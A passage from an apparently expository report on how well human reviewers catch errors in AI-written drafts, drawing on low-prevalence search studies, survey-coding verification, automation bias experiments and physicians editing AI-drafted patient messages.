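Reviewers of AI drafts get no feedback on whether each decision was right, so laboratory studies that give constant feedback may exaggerate the shift to expect in an office. But the effect can occur without feedback. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, gave none, and their participants' miss rate rose from 10% to 31% as targets became rarer.

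Reviewers also get some feedback when they check sources. Each lookup shows whether a suspicion was justified, and when errors are rare, most suspicions are wrong. A reviewer who has opened 20 sources and found 19 statements correct has learned much the same lesson as a participant who sees "correct" after every "absent". Reviewers get no such feedback on statements they pass without a lookup, so they never learn about the errors they missed.

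In some tasks without feedback, people instead become more willing to report a target as targets become rarer. Levari and colleagues showed people dots one at a time, in shades from purple to blue, and asked which were blue. As blue dots became rarer, people began to call some purplish dots blue. Other participants did the same with threatening faces and unethical research proposals. Levari and colleagues called this prevalence-induced concept change, because the category seems to widen when its clear members become scarce. One explanation is that after a long run of "no" answers, people start to doubt their idea of what they are looking for.

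Lyu and colleagues later showed that, in tasks of this kind, feedback made people stricter about what they counted as the rare category, while a lack of feedback made them more lenient. In visual search, withholding feedback mostly removed the shift toward strictness but produced little or no shift toward leniency.

A reviewer could plausibly start to miss real errors or to query acceptable text, depending on how clearly the office has defined an error. A date is right or wrong, however rare wrong dates are. "Overstated" and "insufficiently supported" are matters of degree, like the blueness of a dot, so a reviewer who has found nothing wrong in a dozen briefs may start to query rounded figures and mild adjectives. Those extra queries would make the review look thorough while wrong dates still got through.

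Giving reviewers feedback less often may have a different effect from giving it constantly. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect of summaries given at the end of a block of displays, but all six estimates came from a single publication, which is too little evidence to show that a weekly score is harmless.

### Wandering minds

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, propose that people often miss rare targets because they are thinking about something else. They analyzed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a T of a particular color among Ls. A target appeared in 10% of the displays for 27 of them and in half of the displays for the other 33. After one in four displays, the program asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or about something else. Participants received no feedback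 on their answers.

People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and the low-prevalence group missed more than the other group. Dewis and colleagues compared statistical models of these misses. The best model included mind wandering but not prevalence, and models without mind wandering did far worse. If the best model were complete, rarity would have no effect of its own.

Dewis and colleagues conclude more cautiously that prevalence influences misses both directly and by making people's minds wander. Their best model was often only slightly better than the others, and in a separate analysis of the same misses, prevalence still had an effect after they accounted for mind wandering. They also think they underestimated the wandering, since asking people about it every few displays may have brought their attention back.

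Their other results also support the criterion account. Mind wandering made people slower to answer "absent" and led to more false alarms, whereas low prevalence made them faster and led to fewer. A rise in both misses and false alarms would lower measured sensitivity, but Caruso and colleagues found no reliable loss across their 62 comparisons. A stricter criterion and shorter searches fit those results better.

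It is also unclear whether rarity made people's minds wander. The low-prevalence group reported more mind wandering on displays with a target, but not clearly more on displays without one. Participants couldn't know before searching which kind of display they would see, so seeing or missing a target may have influenced how they remembered the previous few seconds. An experiment that manipulated boredom directly, instead of asking about it afterward, would provide stronger evidence.

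Most likely, expecting few errors makes people stop searching sooner and require stronger evidence before reporting one, and boredom causes additional misses. The two problems need different remedies in an office. A break may restore a reviewer's attention, but the reviewer can return still expecting few errors.

### Hasty keys

Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people noticed many of the "missed" targets, but only after answering. After pressing "absent" dozens of times in a row, a person might press it again out of habit and see the target a moment too late. They tested this on 20 young adults, who looked for a tool among toys, birds, clothing, fruit and vegetables. Half of them could press a key during the next display to reverse their previous answer.

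| Displays with a target | Misses without a correction key | False alarms without the key | Misses with the key, before corrections | Misses with the key, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 27% | 10% |

Participants used the key almost only to correct misses. After these corrections, the effect of prevalence was no longer statistically significant. In the group without the key, people answered about a quarter of a second faster before a miss than before a successful detection, and they slowed down afterward, as if some had noticed the mistake. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rare targets cause hasty actions more than failures of perception.

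The rates in the group without the key fit signal detection theory very well. They give a d' of about 3.7 at all three prevalences, so only the criterion changed. People were also too reluctant to report a target, even if misses and false alarms are counted as equally bad. At 2% prevalence, the threshold that minimizes total errors for that d' would miss about 21% of the targets, but people missed 31%. Fleck and Mitroff had told them to treat a missed tool as dangerous, which should have made them less reluctant. But this calculation doesn't show which of the two explanations is right, because a habit of pressing "absent" would also reduce both hits and false alarms.

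Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 with a harder search, through simulated X-rays of baggage. They too let people correct their answers, but people still missed more targets when targets were rare. Wolfe and colleagues had also tried giving people "speeding tickets" for answering too fast. People answered more slowly but still missed many targets. Fleck and Mitroff objected that participants might have waited before starting to search, or might not have slowed down enough to overcome the habit.

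Fleck and Mitroff's result is also weaker than their title suggests. Only ten people had the correction key, and each saw only 20 targets in the rarest condition. Even with corrections counted, their miss rate still rose from 4% to 10%. With so few people, a real difference of that size could fail to reach statistical significance. Hasty key presses probably explain a good part of the effect in quick, easy searches, but less of it when the target is hard to recognize.

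Reading a 1,000-word brief differs from Fleck and Mitroff's task because the reader doesn't press a key every three seconds, but software that shows one claim at a time beside an "approve" button recreates the task almost exactly. A button to undo the last approval would be easy to add, and would help a reviewer who notices a wrong total just after clicking, but not one who doesn't realize the total is wrong.

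### Mammograms and very rare targets

Fleck and Mitroff doubted that their result applied to radiologists, who typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and so have less reason to rush. They cited a 2003 laboratory study by Gur and colleagues, in which prevalence had no significant effect on how accurately radiologists detected disease. But when Gur and colleagues reanalyzed those data in 2008, they found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence, which suggests a criterion shift.

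Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, studied the question in a hospital. Over nine months they added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cancer cases from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognizing an added case. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing they were in a study.

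The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. Specialists in the same practice could see these cancers, and the radiologists had the time and motive to look for them. The result agrees with the one for cytologists.

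Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than prevalence. They argue that motivation can't explain the extra misses in the clinic, because it should have been higher there, where the patients seemed real. False positives fell from 27% in the laboratory to 20% in the clinic, which was not a significant difference. If the radiologists had only become stricter about calling a mammogram abnormal, a 30% miss rate should have come with about 10% false positives. This suggests that something else was involved, and interruptions or haste in the clinic may account for some of the misses, though the figures are rough because they rest on 50 normal mammograms. Prevalence is still the most likely main cause, because the pattern matches the laboratory work well.

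Most of the search experiments used a prevalence of 2% or more, so they can't show what happens at much lower rates. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, used data from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for forbidden objects in X-rays of luggage. The game supplied millions of searches, far more than a laboratory could run. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, an article by the Association for Psychological Science, reports that 30 of the 78 forbidden items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. When one of these appeared, players found it 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

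Across the items, detection closely followed the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency reduced detection by about the same amount. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shift grew roughly linearly with the difference in prevalence. On their line, a drop from 10% to 1% would add about 0.5 to the shift, and a further drop from 1% to 0.1% only about 0.05. The two patterns look similar over the range that laboratories usually test but lead to opposite expectations for very good AI drafts. If the linear pattern holds, reviewers would get only slightly worse as errors fell below 1%, whereas if the logarithmic pattern holds, they would get considerably worse with each further improvement in the drafts.

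The game provides better evidence below 1%, but only because Caruso and colleagues had so few studies in that range. The game wasn't a controlled experiment on single objects, and some of the rarest items may also have been harder to see.

The game is relevant to reviewing because it varied how often each kind of object appeared. Mitroff and Biggs point to a similar pattern in mammography, where about 0.5% of cases show cancer but one sign of it, a distortion in the structure of the tissue, appears in fewer than 0.05%. Errors in AI drafts also come in different kinds. Suppose 1% of statements are wrong and one error in twenty is an invented reference. A reviewer would then see an invented reference once in 2,000 statements, or once in 40 briefs. If reviewers respond to the frequency of each kind of error, as Becker and colleagues' participants did with their two letters, they may notice wrong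 figures but miss nearly all invented references, a difference that an average catch rate would hide.

### Rare malicious emails and AI drafts

There is much less evidence on text, and most of it concerns email. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, had people handle 300 emails in a simulated clerical job. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails, depending on the participant. They were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell logarithmically as attacks became rarer.

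Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox". As filters remove more attacks, people become more likely to fall for each one that remains. The total number of successful attacks can still fall. A participant faced 60 attacks at 20% prevalence and only three at 1%. Even if all three had succeeded, a filter that removed the other 57 would have reduced the total, unless the participant would have caught at least 57 of the 60 without it.

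Three attacks per person is also very little data. The security company Kaspersky, in *Phishing psychology* (2019), puts the sample at 33 students. If the groups were equal in size, the result for the 1% condition depends on about 33 attacks.

Wei's (2023) master's thesis, *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, later failed to replicate the finding. It used real emails, and more of them, with phishing rates of 1%, 3%, 5% and 20%. Misses, criterion and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups. Miss rates are imprecise when attacks are rare, so this doesn't show that prevalence has no effect, but it does mean that one small positive result can't settle the matter.

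Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, concluded that low prevalence and a heavy email load can both affect how people classify messages. Their participants detected phishing at close to chance levels and were overconfident about it.

Phishing emails also differ from errors in AI drafts. Attackers word the emails to deceive, and many contain clues such as an odd sender address or an unexpected attachment. A wrong date in a brief may have no such clue. An email user can be suspicious of a whole message, whereas a reviewer has to find a single wrong statement among 50.

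No published experiment appears to have given human reviewers AI-written text and varied the error rate down to about 1%, and the same seems true of proofreading and fact-checking. In the *EduPanel* study, experts checked AI assessments in which about a quarter of the ratings had errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) varies the error rate in AI-written financial briefs, but the reviewer is another AI model.

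The low-prevalence effect is therefore a well-founded prediction for people who review AI text, but no one has yet measured it in them. The prediction is strongest for errors that reviewers can recognize on the page, because those most resemble a tool in a suitcase. For errors that reviewers can find only by checking a source, the prediction depends on whether they open fewer sources as they come to trust the drafts. That would be a form of early quitting, but no search experiment measured it, because the pictures contained everything the participants needed.

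Testing the prediction would take a lot of reading. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misses from 20% at a high error rate to 30% at a 1% error rate, researchers would need about 290 errors in each condition. At 1% prevalence, that means 29,000 statements, or roughly 30 reviewers reading twenty briefs each. At 24 minutes a brief, each reviewer would work for eight hours. Differences between reviewers would require an even larger sample.

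## Checking figures that an AI has already filled in

A reviewer of AI text starts with an answer, such as a company's emissions for 2020, and only has to accept or reject it, whereas a baggage screener gets no hint about whether a bag contains a weapon. Survey statisticians call checking an answer while looking at it dependent verification. For decades, clerks in statistical offices checked one another's work this way and let a large share of the wrong answers stand. In a recent experiment, people used the same method to check figures they thought an AI had extracted.

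### Ten emissions figures

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, recruited 2,784 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the participant marked the figure as correct or incorrect. (Scope 3 emissions come from a company's value chain, such as business travel, but not from its own operations or the energy it buys.) The researchers had actually written the figures themselves, without an AI, to control which ones were wrong. They modeled the errors on mistakes that language models had made with similar tables.

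The researchers varied three things independently, which produced eight groups. Half the participants had to type the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong, while the others only had to mark it. For half, the first three figures were all correct, and for the rest all three were wrong. They also offered half the participants a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they finished among the most accurate 10%.

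The first three figures were meant to give participants an impression of the AI, so the researchers scored only the last seven, four of which were wrong. They calculated each participant's miss rate, false alarm rate and overall accuracy.

Few reviewers work in conditions as good as the participants had. The source was on the same screen as the figure, with the rules for judging it underneath, and participants spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the last seven tables. Someone reading a 50-statement brief at normal speed spends 4.8 seconds on each statement.

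### Which errors people caught

Participants caught 82% of the misspelt or invented numbers, such as a figure with one digit mistaken for another. They caught about 77% of the errors in which the number appeared in the table but belonged to a different year or scope. When they had to apply a definition to see that the figure was wrong, they caught only 31%. The definitions required, for example, that a figure cover the whole company and be an absolute amount instead of a percentage.

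People caught 31% of those errors, when flipping a coin would have caught half. This suggests that most of them either believed the figure met the definition or never thought about the definition. Having the source in view helps reviewers find errors by matching one number to another, but it helps much less when they also have to understand what the number measures.

The difference would matter a lot in a finished document. If 1% of the statements in the 50-statement brief are wrong, a reviewer who catches 82% of errors will still leave at least one in the brief 8.6% of the time. A reviewer who catches 31% will leave at least one 29% of the time, which is not much better than the 39.5% for a brief that nobody reviews.

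In one table, from the company BlackBerry, 79% of participants rejected the supposed AI's figure even though it was correct. To recognize that it was correct, they had to know the difference between market-based and location-based counting of Scope 2 emissions. Beck and colleagues concede that crowdworkers were unlikely to know this and that a different table might have been more informative. Many offices also assign technical drafts to whoever is free, whether or not that person has the knowledge to check them.

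### Effort, money and opinions about AI

Participants who had to type a correction missed more errors and raised fewer false alarms than those who only had to mark a figure as wrong. This is consistent with using a stricter criterion for flagging figures. Beck and colleagues call the tendency weak.

The effect of typing on accuracy is less clear. Before adjustment, participants who had to type were slightly more accurate, at 68% against 66%. In a regression that adjusted for age, sex, time spent and other factors, accuracy did not change. In the abstract of the study published in Harvard Data Science Review, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reported that people flagged less and accepted more errors, but did not claim that accuracy had changed.

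An office could learn little from a two-point difference in any case, because this score counts a wrongly rejected figure as just as bad as a missed error. Some of the gain may even come from the BlackBerry table, where anything that discouraged people from flagging figures would have raised their scores.

Much review software creates the same imbalance. Approving a statement takes one click, while rejecting it means writing a replacement or explaining the problem. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct those the first group flags. An office with a single reviewer could ask that person to enter the correct value, or the page where they found it, for accepted statements too. That would even out the effort, but at an error rate of 1%, almost all the extra work would be on correct statements.

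Whether the AI's first three figures were all correct or all wrong made no meaningful difference to how well people checked the next seven. This doesn't contradict the low-prevalence effect, because participants in search experiments typically see hundreds of displays and have time to learn how rare targets are. Here they had only three figures to learn from, and they could probably learn from the wrong ones only if they noticed the errors.

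The bonus made no meaningful difference either. It was small, and only one participant in ten could win it, so a larger or more certain reward might work better. But a reward can't help people who don't understand the definition they are supposed to apply.

Participants' opinions of AI mattered more than the bonus or the early record. A week before the task, 1,230 of them had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with a more favorable view missed more errors and were less accurate, even after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. The skeptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

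This finding is based on fewer than half the participants. The researchers could not assign opinions at random, so some other trait of skeptical people may explain it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), people who more often followed an AI's biased advice also trusted AI more in health care, with a correlation of 0.35. But they gave their opinions after working with the AI, which could have shaped their answers. Beck and colleagues avoided that problem by asking a week in advance.

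### Clerks who saw the first answer

Beck and colleagues took their hypotheses from *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012). On this account, checkers accept wrong answers because they try to save mental effort, rely on rules of thumb and trust a source over their own reasoning. They also expect the answers to follow some logic, so they may look for a reason why an odd one could be right.

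The theory comes from work on coding, in which a clerk reads a description of someone's job, or a doctor's list of the causes of a death, and assigns it a number from a classification. *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* (Lyberg, 1986) contrasts dependent verification with independent verification. In independent verification, other clerks code the item without seeing the first clerk's number, and a rule such as a majority vote settles disagreements.

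Statistics Sweden's rule of thumb was that checkers who can see the original numbers leave half of the wrong ones unchanged. Lyberg and colleagues also report that such checkers miss at least half of the errors. In experiments, people who updated a list of housing units did better, but still added only 81% of the units missing from it.

The share of errors that checkers miss depends heavily on the material. To evaluate the dependent check in Sweden's 1965 census, three skilled clerks independently recoded a sample of the forms. In one set of forms, the original clerks made 19 errors in 1,147 cases when coding each person's relationship to the head of the household, an easy item. The check reduced these to 9, a drop of 53%. Coding the person's industry required a three-digit code and more judgment, and the original clerks made 80 errors in 548 cases. The check reduced these to 53, a drop of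 34%.

An American study allows a closer comparison between checkers who saw earlier answers and checkers who didn't. *A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding* (Harris and French, 1980) used 8,973 death certificates on which clerks had already coded the medical conditions. For each batch, one expert saw the codes from the original clerk and a second clerk, while another coded the certificates without seeing any earlier work. Six experts took turns in both roles.

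After Harris and French removed errors that the experts had wrongly attributed to the original clerks, the clerks' estimated error rate was 4.27% when the experts worked blind and 3.60%, about a sixth lower, when they saw the earlier codes. The same experts produced both estimates, so differences in skill can't easily explain the gap. Seeing only one earlier answer might have a larger effect, because these experts also saw a second clerk's code, and any disagreement between the two clerks would have been a sign of a problem.

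Harris and French also asked ten of the better ordinary clerks to check the certificates with the original codes in view. These clerks caught 811 of the 1,180 errors and missed 369, or 31%. They also marked 357 correct codes as wrong. The two kinds of mistakes nearly canceled out, so the clerks' estimate of the error rate, 4.24%, was very close to the true rate. An office that judged its reviewers by whether they flagged about the expected number of errors could overlook both kinds of mistakes.

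The 31% miss rate was probably lower than usual, because the clerks knew that other people would examine their work. Harris and French cite earlier studies in which dependent checkers missed 30% to 70% of errors, depending on the difficulty of the coding, and rarely marked a correct code as wrong. The two common explanations they mention are that checkers favor the original clerk's answer in doubtful cases and that changing a code takes more work than leaving it. During regular work in 1973, checkers had to retype only the records they changed, so agreeing with every code was the fastest way to finish, and management paid cash awards for high output.

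Independent verification catches more errors, but it is slower and more expensive. It can also fail when several people make the same mistake. Lyberg cites tests in which 0.7% to 1.8% of the codes chosen by a majority were wrong.

An office could check some AI output independently. For example, a reviewer could read a company's filing and write down its quarterly sales before looking at the figure in the memo. This is harder with prose, because a reviewer who hasn't read a sentence doesn't know which fact to look up. Someone would first have to turn each statement into a question that doesn't give away the AI's answer, such as "What were net sales in the third quarter?"

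Better drafts can also make up for weak checking. Lyberg imagines two groups of clerks, one with a 10% error rate and the other with 20%, and assumes that each group catches half the errors when it checks the other's work. If the weaker clerks do the coding and the better ones check it, 10% of the final codes are wrong. If they swap jobs, only 5% are wrong. The low-prevalence effect suggests that checkers would catch a smaller share of the better clerks' errors, but the final error rate would rise to 10% only if they caught none.

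### Automation bias and plain difficulty

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A missed error is not proof of it, since the reviewer might have made the same mistake alone. To detect it, researchers need to compare people who saw the machine's answer with people who didn't, or with people who saw the same answer but thought a human had given it. Beck and colleagues had neither comparison group, and they list the lack of a group without AI suggestions as a limitation.

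*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) describes an experiment that did have an unassisted group. People classified images made up of dark and light cells, a task easy enough that they made almost no errors on most images. The AI's advice was biased for images with one mix of cells. People who had this advice made more errors on those images than people who worked alone, so the difficulty of the task can't explain the extra errors.

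In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers one student exercise with five answers, a list marking each answer right or wrong, and a score of 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the score and others that an AI had.

The score was always wrong. In the harsh condition, four answers were right, so the student deserved 8. In the lenient condition, one was right, so the student deserved 2. Each teacher then gave a grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the grade the student deserved.

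| Score shown | Fair score | Average distance, "colleague" label | Average distance, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

The label made a statistically significant difference only in the harsh condition. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the AI label increased the distance from the fair score by 0.30 points, or 22% of the distance under the colleague label. Without that adjustment, the averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%.

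In the lenient condition, the adjusted difference was −0.11 points (95% confidence interval −0.63 to 0.41). The interval includes an effect as large as the one in the harsh condition, so the lenient result alone is weak evidence that the label had no effect there. Goulas and colleagues did find a significant difference between the two conditions when they analyzed them together.

They attribute much of the effect to teachers' belief that the harsh AI was competent. This explanation is doubtful, because teachers rated the AI's ability lower than the colleague's in both conditions, although the gap was smaller in the harsh one. Teachers also gave these ratings after grading, and may have adjusted them to justify their grades.

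The AI label accounts for only a small part of the remaining error. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points from the fair score. In the harsh condition, teachers who thought a colleague had graded the exercise were still 1.4 points away on average, though they only had to count the right answers. The AI label added another 0.2 or 0.3 points. Some of the error may be deliberate, since teachers commented that they consider illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances when they grade.

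People can also trust an AI too little. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave an AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident about their own information. Yet the same people made less effort when the AI was confident. A reviewer may therefore distrust the AI on subjects they think they know and barely check it on others.

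Participants probably missed errors in the emissions figures mainly because those errors were hard to catch. The same participants caught 82% of one kind of error and 31% of another, which a general tendency to trust the AI wouldn't explain. The AI's answer for the BlackBerry table was correct, yet 79% of participants overruled it. Automation bias is a more plausible cause of the misses on simple errors, where about one participant in five accepted the wrong number even though the correct one was on the screen. The higher miss rate among people who viewed AI favorably also suggests some automation bias. But the death certificate study shows that an earlier answer can influence experts even when it comes from another person, so some of the apparent trust in AI may be a readiness to accept any answer already on the page.

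An office needs to know why its reviewers miss errors. Hiding the AI's answer until the reviewer has found their own should reduce automation bias, but it won't help a reviewer who doesn't understand how companies count Scope 2 emissions. That reviewer needs training, or a colleague who knows the subject.

The experiments with wrong emissions figures and wrong grades both had far more errors than a good AI draft would. Four of the seven scored emissions figures were wrong, and so was every score the teachers saw. Participants missed errors even though errors were common. If only one figure in a hundred were wrong, they would probably miss a larger share because of the low-prevalence effect.

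The coding checks give some idea of how well reviewers catch rarer errors. Swedish clerks coding people's relationship to the head of the household got 1.7% of cases wrong, close to the working figure of 1% for AI drafts, and the check left 47% of those errors in place. That share is based on only 19 errors, so the long-run figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 70%. In the industry codes, the check left 66% of the errors in place, although they were nearly nine times as common. Difficulty can evidently matter more than rarity when the tasks differ this much, so an office can't predict its reviewers' catch rate from the error rate alone.

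## Physicians reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients

Many patients in the United States write to their doctors through a patient portal, a secure website connected to their medical records. By 2025 more than 100 health systems were using generative AI to help clinicians with these messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The physician reads the patient's message and the AI's draft, then sends the draft, edits it or writes a new reply. Unlike the crowdworkers who checked emissions figures, these reviewers are experts, and they read ordinary prose.

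### Four faulty drafts among eighteen

In April 2025, Joshua Biro and colleagues published a test in *npj Digital Medicine* of whether physicians catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. They gave 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI draft, and asked them to edit the drafts and send them to fictitious patients. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the researchers then checked whether each physician's edits had removed the error.

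The four errors called for different kinds of checking. One draft had a typo in a medication's name, which a physician could spot from the draft alone unless the typo produced the name of another drug. Another draft gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. A physician would have to know the current guidance to catch that error, because the patient's record wouldn't help.

The other two drafts left out urgent advice. One didn't address signs of a possible blood clot. The other gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill within days if untreated. The signs were presumably in the messages, so the physician had to compare each message with its draft to notice what was missing. Fixing either reply required adding advice, not just deleting a sentence.

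Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to adequately address each of the four errors, according to a brief from the medical reference service epocrates. The average physician missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one fixed all four. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* that the physicians caught omissions at about the same rate as objective errors.

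For each faulty draft, seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent it unedited, and another four to eight must have edited it but left the error in. A hospital that logged edits as evidence of review would have counted those who edited as careful.

Afterward, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. Since only one of the 20 had fixed every error, at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe had submitted at least one reply with an error. Their opinion was reasonable for most of the drafts, because 14 of the 18 were sound. But a hospital can't use its physicians' confidence to judge how well they review.

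### How far the result carries

With 20 physicians, the miss rates are imprecise. If 13 of 20 miss an error, the share among all similar physicians could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 82%, so the difference between 13 and 15 misses doesn't show which error was harder to catch. The small number of errors is a bigger problem than the small number of physicians. As with the emissions figures, catch rates can differ widely between kinds of error, so four other errors might have given a very different average.

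The simulation could also have raised or lowered the miss rate. The physicians may have been less careful than usual because a bad reply could not hurt a fictitious patient. But knowing that researchers would examine their work, and having no patients waiting, may have made them more careful. The radiologists in the mammogram study missed more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory, although cancers were also rarer in the clinic.

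In practice, physicians also discard most drafts, and an error in a discarded draft can't reach the patient. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes live pilots in which clinicians used 12% to 20% of the drafts, rising to 36% in the follow-up period of one pilot. In that pilot, clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with minimal edits or none. The simulation may overstate how often errors from early systems reached patients. This protection will presumably shrink as drafts improve and physicians use more of them.

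Biro and colleagues had no comparison group of physicians who replied without AI. This doesn't bias the miss rate, but it means the study can't show how much automation bias contributed to the misses. A physician working alone could also mistake ketoacidosis for a stomach bug or rely on last year's vaccine guidance. The study is therefore better evidence about how well physician review catches errors in drafts than about whether drafts cause physicians to make more errors.

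The high error rate, four faulty drafts in 18 (22%), probably made the result look better than it would be with a good model. Hu and colleagues review a simulation with cancer patients' messages in which about 7% of drafts by GPT-4, a model from 2023, posed a risk of severe harm or death. If errors are rarer still, the low-prevalence effect suggests that physicians would miss a larger share of them, though fewer in total.

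However, a physician who reviews only 18 messages has little chance to learn how often the drafts are wrong. The participants may have relied mostly on their prior expectations of AI. If so, the 22% error rate did less to keep them alert than it would have over several hundred messages.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became complacent because most of the drafts were sound, and mention a possible vigilance decrement. Their design can't confirm this, because every physician saw the same proportion of faulty drafts. Eighteen messages would also be a short session for a vigilance decrement to appear.

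### What the Dartmouth study measured

Physicians would probably catch more errors if they checked each draft more thoroughly, but editing may already take too long. In July 2026, Dartmouth College announced a study of 146,000 patient conversations and warned that physicians may spend more time editing AI drafts than they would writing the replies themselves. The announcement, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, leaves measuring actual editing time to future work.

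*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) estimated how far AI drafts were from replies that clinicians had written. A language model went through each clinician's reply sentence by sentence and looked for matching content in the draft. Content found only in the reply counted as something the clinician would have to add, and content found only in the draft counted as something to delete. No clinician edited a draft for the comparison, and nobody counted missed errors.

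The large number of conversations is also misleading, because about 144,000 of them served as training data. The researchers built three test sets of 300, 300 and 100 messages from the remaining 2,000. They tested the commercial models only on the set of 100, whose messages were partly synthetic.

They summarized the distance in a score that combines precision (P), the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, with recall (R), the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contained:

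score = 2PR / (P + R)

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result among commercial models, with a precision of 0.20, a recall of 0.43 and a score of 0.26. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret this score as a 26% reduction in edits, but the significance of that reduction depends on the baseline.

Suppose the clinician's reply contains 100 units of content. With a recall of 0.43, the draft supplies 43 of them, and with a precision of 0.20, the draft must be 215 units long. The clinician must add 57 units and delete 172, for a total of 229 changes. Deleting the whole draft and writing the reply from scratch would take 315. Editing therefore saves 27%, close to the published score, which is an average over many replies.

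But a physician starting from a blank page writes only 100 units and deletes nothing, so the draft saves work only if reading and deleting a unit takes less than a quarter of the effort of writing one. A pleasantry could easily take that little effort, but a paragraph of medical advice could easily take more because the physician has to think about it before deleting it. The study therefore makes it plausible that editing can take longer than writing, but it doesn't show how often it does.

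A low score also doesn't mean that a draft is bad. When Seegmiller and colleagues used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, the average score was 0.24, slightly below Gemini's. Clinicians evidently differ a lot in what they choose to tell patients. Conversely, if nine sentences of a ten-sentence draft matched the physician's own reply and the tenth gave the wrong dose, the draft would still score about 0.9, and a busy physician might well send it.

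Some of the differences look like errors of omission. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while the small models that the researchers ran unadapted did so in 2%. In Dartmouth's example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseated. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require some changes in diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

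### The time a draft saves

Studies of live use have found small time savings or none. Hu and colleagues review a trial of 10,679 replies in which physicians with access to drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply and sent longer messages. In another pilot with 162 clinicians, reading and writing times didn't change, although the clinicians reported a lower workload and less exhaustion. A study at New York University found that using a draft cut response time by 7%, or about 20 seconds, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*.

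Saving twenty seconds per message leaves very little time for checking. If looking up the current vaccine guidance takes three minutes, one such lookup in every nine messages uses up the entire saving. A physician who verifies something in every message will be much slower than one who writes without a draft, unless the unaided physician would have looked up the same facts.

Better drafts should save more time. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author of the Dartmouth study, says the physicians he works with save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that drafts will help substantially once physicians need to edit less than 30% of the content. But drafts that need few edits usually contain few errors, so physicians are likely to miss the largest share of errors in the drafts that save the most time. If physicians check better drafts as thoroughly as before, much of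 the time saving disappears.

Physicians have to read the patient's message anyway, so with almost no extra effort they could decide whether it describes an emergency before looking at the draft. That would make the most important judgment independent of the AI's answer. It might have helped with the blood clot and the ketoacidosis, but not with the outdated vaccine guidance.

### Discharge papers and visit notes

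Clinicians also review and sign visit notes drafted by ambient scribes, programs that listen to the consultation. In *From authoring to editing* (October 2026), Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg complained that studies of these programs had measured time and workload but not whether clinicians catch the errors. Surveys can't measure this. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 44% of British general practitioners who used such tools said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation, but they couldn't report the errors they had overlooked.

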